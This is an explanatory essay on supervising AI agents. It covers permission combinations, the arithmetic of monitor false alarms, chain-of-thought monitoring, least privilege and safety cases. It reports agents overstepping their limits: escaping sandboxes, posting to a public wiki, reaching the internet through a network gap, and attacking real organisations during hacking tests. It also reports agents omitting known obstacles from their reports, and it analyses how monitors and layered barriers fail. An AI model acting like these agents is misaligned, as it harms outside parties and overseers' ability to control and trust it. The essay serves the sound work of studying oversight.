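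All these tests measure whether an agent can get out. They don't measure whether training has made agents less inclined to try, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September partly because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to delay a product over this problem, but also that its August plan had not yet solved it.

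OpenAI now tests for the temptation that its agents faced in July. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a weakness planted as bait, while it works on difficult ExploitGym problems. Another section covers unintended communication between agents. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. But the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. Such omissions should have become rarer if rewards for honest reporting were working well.

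In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust. But a model released in November may have learned many of its habits before OpenAI changed its training, so these results are an early and imperfect test of the remedies. A better test would use a closed network to give deliberately broken tasks to versions of a model from before and after the changes, and count how often each reports the fault, gives up or looks for a way out.

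## Why an agent with many tools is hard to monitor

An agent can be hard to supervise even if it hides nothing and never tries to get around its limits. Its overseer gets a long list of commands, nearly all of them routine, and has to notice the few that do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login credentials to an internal computer cluster. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they were trying to help but went further than the user intended.

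### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

A customer service agent at the web shop might need to read order records, look up parcels on a courier's website and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent email the customer list to a stranger. It could do this by mistake, or because someone had planted instructions on a web page it read. Removing its access to the records would prevent this leak, and removing its access to email would make it harder.

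Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Reading the report and using the internet were both ordinary actions for the agent, but an automatic check blocked the combination.

An overseer could try to review combinations of permissions in advance, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions. With n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 40 make 780. A patient reviewer could check 780 pairs, but 40 permissions also make 9,880 groups of three.

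A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web-search tasks had internet access that OpenAI intended only for reading. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the agents found they could also write to DSEWiki, a German-language programming site. They used it as a message board and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages. A reviewer who approved "read the web" would not have known that the permission also let the agents post.

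### How sequences multiply

The order of an agent's actions matters too, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each added tool. An agent taking six steps has 1 million possible sequences with 10 tools (10⁶) and about 4.1 billion with 40 tools (40⁶). A tester checking one sequence per second would need about 12 days to cover the 10-tool agent and about 130 years to cover the 40-tool agent. These counts leave out the settings of each call, such as which file the agent opens.

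Most of these sequences are pointless or harmless, and nobody has to list them all. A single rule, such as "no email to outside addresses after opening customer records", covers every sequence that contains both steps. But rules cover only the combinations someone thought of, and this one would also stop the agent from answering customers by email. The overseer still has to keep a record of what the agent did and review it.

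### Effects on computers the overseer doesn't control

The web shop's log can show that its agent contacted an outside service, but what happened next may be recorded only on that service's computers. Two outside researchers found about 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. The case shows that important evidence of what agents did can be on someone else's website. OpenAI already knew about the incident, although Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story.

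OpenAI reports another case, from a cyber range run by AISI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software on the range. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI considered the actions unsanctioned because the task didn't require them and they involved real services outside the range. The agent was still working on its assigned task, so a reviewer had to know exactly where the range ended to recognise the problem.

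### How people supervise agents at work

Agents also act faster than people can review. Claude Code used to ask for approval before most commands by default, and Anthropic has published data on how users handled these requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

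New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, which may be right. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users catch more dangerous actions, because the reasons for interrupting were mostly practical. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

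Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, and a reviewer is more likely to misjudge each one. Claude Code compensated a little by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

When users have to approve each action, they rarely refuse. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. A quarter of sessions began with approval requests switched off altogether.

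A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the testers didn't know that. The researchers compared their decisions with those of a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action:

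| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Together they would have caught 943, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point to the classifier's result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

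The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own databases might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain why performance fell during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also used these results to justify making the classifier the default, in place of individual approvals, for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August.

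An agent that makes fewer requests also works unattended for longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Several agents working at once can produce far more than anyone could read in time. Redwood Research counted 70,000 messages and files on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need over 190 hours to read them all.

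### Why most alarms are false

If agents take too many actions for people to review, a program can monitor them and flag any that look harmful. Suppose a company's agents take 1 million actions, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch about 10 harmful actions and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 will be real. At two minutes each, the alarms will take about 34 hours to review, and a reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one.

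The share of alarms that are real is:

real share = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. Because harmful actions are rare in this example, f matters most. Raising c to 100% would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to 0.001%, a hundredth of its original value.

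Anthropic has published error rates for an earlier version of its classifier. A fast filter judges each action first, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The last two rows below apply those error rates to the same million actions:

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monitor | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 85,000 | 0.01% |
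| Filter plus slower check | 8.3 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but misses more harmful actions. The full system missed 17% of the harmful actions, but Anthropic measured this on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the type of case. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the risky changes never reached it, because the system allows some file edits without a check. The scenarios were unusually hard, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by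 the user.

False alarms do less damage if nobody has to review them. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the system prompts the agent to find a safer way and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. But an agent can make several attempts before anyone looks. If it proposed three harmful actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

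### What changes when a monitor judges the whole sequence

Suppose the million actions are split into 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and the 10 harmful actions fall in 10 different sessions. A monitor that judged whole sessions with the same error rates would raise about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be real instead of one in 100.

This assumes the monitor can judge 100 actions as accurately as one, which may be too optimistic. Each alarm would also take longer to review. Judging only at the end of a session would be too late to prevent harm, so the monitor has to judge the sequence again after each new action, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

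Sequences of actions also provide better evidence than single actions. Suppose an agent opens the full customer list, copies it to a new file and contacts an unfamiliar address, and each of these steps is five times as common in harmful sessions as in ordinary ones. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, any one of the steps raises the probability of harm to only about 0.5%, so a monitor that looked at each step alone would have good reason to ignore all of them. Together, the three steps raise the probability to about 11%, provided they are independent signs.

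OpenAI turned to this kind of monitoring after problems with a model built to work by itself for very long periods. It had given some employees access to the model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the model's work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked for a public post, and the model followed the contest's rules. Its sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up when blocked, but this one found a way out after an hour and posted its result.

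OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but it shows how an effect can spread too far for an overseer to contain before anyone reacts.

On another task, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result. It paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that reads the entire sequence of actions. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

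When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. OpenAI didn't publish a rate, but it rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. That rating was lenient in at least one case, in which the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on one machine and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the following weeks. However, the monitor covered employees' use of one model, and OpenAI extended monitoring to training and testing only after the attack on Hugging Face.

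### The training run of 20 September

The extended system reads the sequence of actions and any available reasoning, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It caught a real case on 20 September 2026.

An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but after several failures it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report:

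| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 a.m. | The agent receives its first answer from outside |
| 10:02 a.m. | The monitor raises an alert of the highest priority |
| By 10:05 a.m. | A person acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 p.m. | Staff stop the run |

The alert came well within OpenAI's 30-minute target. Under the company's rules, staff must pause a run if they can't dismiss an alarm within another 30 minutes, so they should have paused this one by about 10:32. They paused it two hours late. OpenAI says that an automatic shutdown did not happen and that people were unsure whether they should stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that early signs before that breach also did not lead to a stop.

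The agent sent the chatbot 18 questions after its first successful test and never identified the author, so the delay seems to have done little harm. The same delay could be much more serious with an agent attacking a company.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The agent did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but OpenAI later found other cases of outside access that hadn't triggered an alert of the expected severity. The agent made the attempt even though, according to OpenAI, the training reward already penalised this behavior correctly. OpenAI abandoned training of this model and added blocks at two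 independent layers of its network.

### What the chain of thought adds

A log shows that an agent opened a customer's record, but usually not why. The agent may be checking whether a discount applied correctly or looking for a password it could use elsewhere, and the first command could be the same in both cases. The agent's chain of thought may reveal its purpose, so reading it can expose a problem before the agent acts on that purpose. OpenAI's long-running model wrote openly that it was working around a check, which made its purpose much clearer than its separate actions did.

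Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous step is fine. The classifier also performed worse in tests when it could read everything. Anthropic considers monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning complementary, because the first can catch a harmful action whose reasoning sounds innocent, and the second can catch a harmful plan whose actions still look harmless. If one monitor missed 17% of cases and the other 20%, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 3.4% of cases. In practice that figure would be higher, because some cases are hard for both.

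A model's chain of thought can also mislead monitors, because it doesn't always reflect the model's real motives, according to research by Anthropic and others cited in Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. If training punished a model whenever it wrote about a shortcut, the model might stop writing about shortcuts but keep taking them. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

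### Granting less

A simpler answer to many of these problems is to give an agent only the permissions it needs for one task and take them away when it finishes. Security specialists call this least privilege. The web shop's repair agent would have an hour to edit the discount file and run the tests on a copy of the software, with no access to email or customer records. With three tools over six steps, it could follow 729 sequences instead of 4.1 billion, and none of them would leak a customer's address. This protection doesn't depend on how fast anyone reviews the agent's work.

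In a comment on Anthropic's experiment, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve command after command, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He is also impressed by how effectively the newest models find ways through barriers. He therefore wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm in the wrong circumstances.

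Least privilege takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new ability, and that any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Users get tired of this work and grant more access than they should. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

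Agents with less freedom also get less done. Anthropic says that users on business plans who switched from approving actions individually to using its classifier completed about 25% more software changes. These users chose to switch, so some may have been more productive anyway, but frequent stops plausibly slow an agent down.

Long tasks don't necessarily need broad permissions. An agent could work on a mathematical proof for weeks with little more than a text file and a program that checks proofs. Least privilege is harder to apply when nobody can predict what a task will require. A fault in the web shop's checkout might lie in the discount code, the database or the payment company's service, so the agent may need access to any of them. If it asks for each new permission, the programmer is back to approving a stream of requests. The permissions needed are also hard to predict for research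 on the live web and for responding to a break-in, where an agent may need control of many machines at once.

Some jobs require the dangerous combination of tools. To answer questions about orders, the customer service agent must be able to both read the records and write to customers. The shop could have the agent draft a reply and a separate program send it only to the address on the order. This prevents the agent from emailing a stranger, though the reply could still contain another customer's details. Splitting work between agents adds another risk, because the second agent can mistake an instruction from the first for one from the user. Anthropic's system therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another, and checks the second agent's actions before it returns the result.

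When an agent needs broad permissions, people can review only the actions that can't be undone. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need 8 approvals, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully. However, a model produced the estimate by classifying individual actions, nearly half of them in software engineering. A customer service agent would send email all day, and most of its important actions would be irreversible.

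## Why hacking skill puts oversight itself at risk

Monitors, narrow permissions and approval requests work only while the agent can't change the software behind them. It is safe to assume that most agents can't. A customer service agent that is poor at hacking will stay within its permissions even if the software enforcing them has flaws, because it can't find those flaws. An agent that has practised finding flaws in software may find these too.

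### Oversight as software

Logs, permissions, sandboxes and off switches mostly depend on software. The people who write this software make the same kinds of mistakes as the people who wrote Firefox and Linux, where AI models have found hundreds of flaws. So an agent that can hack software in general could probably hack some of the software used to oversee it.

The argument also implies that oversight is least certain for the agents that are best at hacking. A company learns whether a sandbox is secure by having testers try to break out of it. Suppose the sandbox has five flaws, and the testers find and repair four but can't find the fifth. An agent that is worse at hacking than the testers probably won't find it either, but their results are weak evidence of what a better hacker could do.

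OpenAI tries to keep its testers as skilled as its agents by using agents to do the testing, as it did during its September pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its strongest models now do this testing continuously. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Agent testers help close the skill gap, but they are useful only if they can be trusted to report the flaws they find.

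Some controls don't depend on software, such as an air gap, which means that a computer has no physical connection to the internet or to other systems. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, head of cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that air gaps are no longer optional for hacking tests. Air gaps suit training and testing, but an agent that answers customers' email or repairs a live website needs a connection. The people overseeing working agents will therefore still rely mostly on software controls.

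### Ability, opportunity and inclination

An agent that can break its oversight won't necessarily do so. It also needs an opportunity, such as a connection to the computer that stores its logs, and an inclination to overstep the limits of its task when that would help it finish. This inclination need not involve a wish to escape or to hurt anyone. In the test incidents of 2026, the agents were trying to finish exercises that people had set them.

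OpenAI's safeguards, as Help Net Security summarises them, fit this division. Security measures limit what a model can reach, alignment makes unauthorised actions less likely, and monitoring is meant to catch those that still occur, but none of these reduces the model's hacking skill.

An agent endangers oversight only when it has the skill to break through, an opportunity to do so and the inclination to take it. Growing skill makes it harder to count on the other two being absent. If opportunity and inclination were unrelated to skill, they might seldom coincide. For example, if one session in 100 offered an opening and the agent would use one opening in 100, a skilled agent would break through in one session out of 10,000. But a better hacker can create its own opening, as OpenAI's agents did when they exploited an unknown flaw on their way to Hugging Face. Training that rewards unauthorised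 shortcuts can also strengthen skill and inclination together.

### Why measuring the skill is hazardous

A developer needs to know how well a model can hack before deciding which safeguards it needs. A model that refuses to attack will score badly however capable it is, so testers switch off the filters that normally block such requests. They also want realistic conditions, so AISI gave its agents open internet access, which a human attacker would have and which let the agents download tools.

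The result is an agent of unknown ability with extra opportunity and an instruction to attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Testers must therefore decide how strongly to isolate the model before the test shows how capable it is. Experience with older models can mislead them. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

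Testers can instead assume the worst about every strong model. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra and all other hacking-related work. Many jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to better environments. This slows the work, and a sealed test is less like a real attack. Skipping the tests would be riskier still, because the company would then release a model without knowing how well it hacks.

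Sealed tests also don't reliably show what an agent is inclined to do. It may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

### Tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A later search found a seventh run, from January 2026. All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model searches for a hidden string, and all were built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the string.

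| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Outside organisations' systems | Attacked after it had been unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's login details and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | Decided that everything was simulated |
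| Internal research model | 1 | A company's internet-facing application | Stopped when it recognised a real company |

The attacks on other organisations took little skill. Anthropic describes basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how many runs had a way onto the internet as well as on how the models were inclined to act, because a run without access could not have gone wrong like this. Anthropic later rebuilt Mythos 5's situation as a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models did so only after stating that the environment was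 simulated, which was true this time, so the percentages may overstate how often they would act this way against a target they knew was real.

Anthropic also widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A simpler scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found no other case as serious as these four incidents.

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering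 to cooperate, and later agents reused its accounts.

AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, though the activity had been going on since 25 July. The error this time was in the instructions, not an accidentally opened network. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the intended scope. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

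Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, since some agents built on what others had left, but the gap still suggests that models can differ a good deal in how inclined they are to take such actions.

IBM reports a similar case at Meta, in which a misconfigured test gave one of the company's models internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular, which ran this test too, said the model had not escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

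These incidents are stronger evidence of what agents are inclined to do than of whether they can defeat oversight. The agents mostly used access that people had given them, on purpose or by accident. None of AISI's agents tried to break out of its sandbox, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence from its staff. OpenAI has better evidence of agents attacking the barriers themselves. Its agents broke through isolation in July and found new ways out in September, when the company asked them to look.

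### The model that stopped

Anthropic's research model stopped its attack without prompting once it recognised the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic saw this as a reason for cautious optimism, but when researchers later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take more than 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model could have continued indefinitely.

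Whether the model stopped depended largely on whether its reasoning treated the target as real. It stopped every time researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they changed the company's name to a fictitious one. But the model seldom reached the right conclusion by itself.

Mythos 5 showed the same weakness more strongly. Researchers gave separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. In July, Anthropic had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now considers the models' behavior misaligned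 as well, and regrets making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

Reminders helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a thousand-action run may therefore have little effect by the end.

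Letting the agent quit worked better. The research model's problems began when its assigned target shut down. In a replay, researchers told the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. This is good evidence for rewarding honest reports of impossible tasks, at least when the fault is as obvious as a missing target.

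### Whether ordinary precautions would have been enough

Many security practitioners think that AI companies neglected basic precautions and then presented the consequences as a new kind of threat. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects several of their arguments. Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at the US cyber security agency CISA, says that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behavior, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. He considers this a familiar trade-off.

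Others dispute the worst predictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning", because it didn't explain how the swarm would persist or escape law enforcement. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that the strongest models run on what are in effect supercomputers, so they couldn't copy themselves onto ordinary computers and keep running.

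The test incidents largely support the practitioners. Checking the network connection would have revealed Anthropic's mistake before any model ran, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. AISI had no monitor built to watch its exercise in real time.

In AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, agree that known measures would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they think securing agents takes more than applying 30-year-old methods. They expect controls to keep pace with agents only if people invest in research, turn the results into usable tools and reorganise companies so that staff adopt them. They also think extra money would do more good if spent on control, meaning safeguards outside the model, than on alignment. They admit they were too confident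 that AI companies would take basic precautions.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has called it a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, a typical known case of reward hacking involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days to undermine their scoring. In her personal view, the attack was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. She wrote in August that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could compromise the company's monitoring and draw in later, more capable models. She doesn't claim that a takeover would happen in that time.

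Narayanan, Kapoor and Cotra all want stronger safeguards, but they disagree about whether people will see the next failures in time to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the agents' misconduct became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, which they take as support for their view that AI risks develop gradually. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automated scorer. If she is right, a year with no known misconduct would not be reassuring. Tait's point about supercomputers doesn't address her concern, because the operation she fears would run on the AI company's own machines.

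Evidence is mixed on how readily such incidents are noticed. AISI noticed its incident within about three days, through general security monitoring. But Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, even though the model had made no effort to conceal it. Exercises in which agents try to get past a company's defences would be a better test, because the company can count the attempts afterwards and see how many its monitors caught. Cotra's concern becomes more plausible if the share caught falls as models improve, while a steady share would strengthen the case that the risk is gradual and manageable.

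### Independent barriers

Engineers often deal with an unreliable barrier by adding others behind it. Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers, such as a sandbox, a network block and a monitor that can halt it, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose the barriers share a flaw, such as one administrator's password that controls all of them. Let s be the chance that the shared flaw lets the agent through, and r the chance that a barrier fails for a reason of its own. The formula becomes:

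chance that all three fail = s + (1 − s) × r³

In the table, each barrier still fails 1% of the time overall, and only the share of those failures caused by the common flaw changes.

| Share of each barrier's failures due to the common flaw | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

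If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the combined risk is a thousand times higher than simple multiplication gives. A fourth barrier with the same flaw would barely reduce that risk, so the company would do better to find and remove the flaw.

The agent's own skill can cause all three barriers to fail together. If one model in 100 can break all three and the other 99 can't break any, each barrier fails for the same 1% of models, so the combined risk is also 1%. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore least trustworthy for the most skilled agents.

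A monitor can also share a weakness with the agent it watches. When Anthropic ran its newer safeguards on its incident records, a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior, and its filters for hacking requests would have stopped all three incidents tested. Safeguards that rely on different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together.

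Placing controls where the agent can't reach them removes another common cause. An agent's commands run in its sandbox, but the model that writes them runs on other machines. OpenAI has built a stop control into those machines that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. It works even if the agent has taken over its whole sandbox, because the agent needs the model to write every new command. Somebody still has to decide to use the control, and the response on 20 September fell short at that step.

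Records need similar protection. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which doesn't allow later changes. OpenAI's monitoring also uses probes that look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack through the expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

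### Safety cases before training

Somebody still has to check that separate barriers are in place and as independent as the company thinks. Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four categories. One is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, which becomes harder to argue as hacking skill grows. Another is that the controls around the system are strong enough to prevent one.

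On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, these documents would meet the standard of safety cases, but the paper calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models.

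A document would have to address alignment, containment and monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would then write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. A new finding that undermined the case, such as a vulnerability, would trigger a plan to pause all affected training.

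The dissenting report is a sensible addition, because a safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong, and OpenAI's case for the run of 20 September was wrong about internet access. Another proposed rule would automatically pause a run if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because somebody did acknowledge the alert. A rule that paused the run unless somebody showed that the alert was false would have worked better.

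By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage from training to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thinks fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts this would be enough. All the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model.

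Outside checks are less developed. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should get enough access to verify a safety case. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to examine its four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. But METR is investigating after the fact, and no outsider has to approve a run before it starts. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that two laws California enacted on 9 September set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules that include independent assessments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027.

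Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a set level of capability. For the first such level, it wants the proof to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. It suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify the figures it has published for its own models, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
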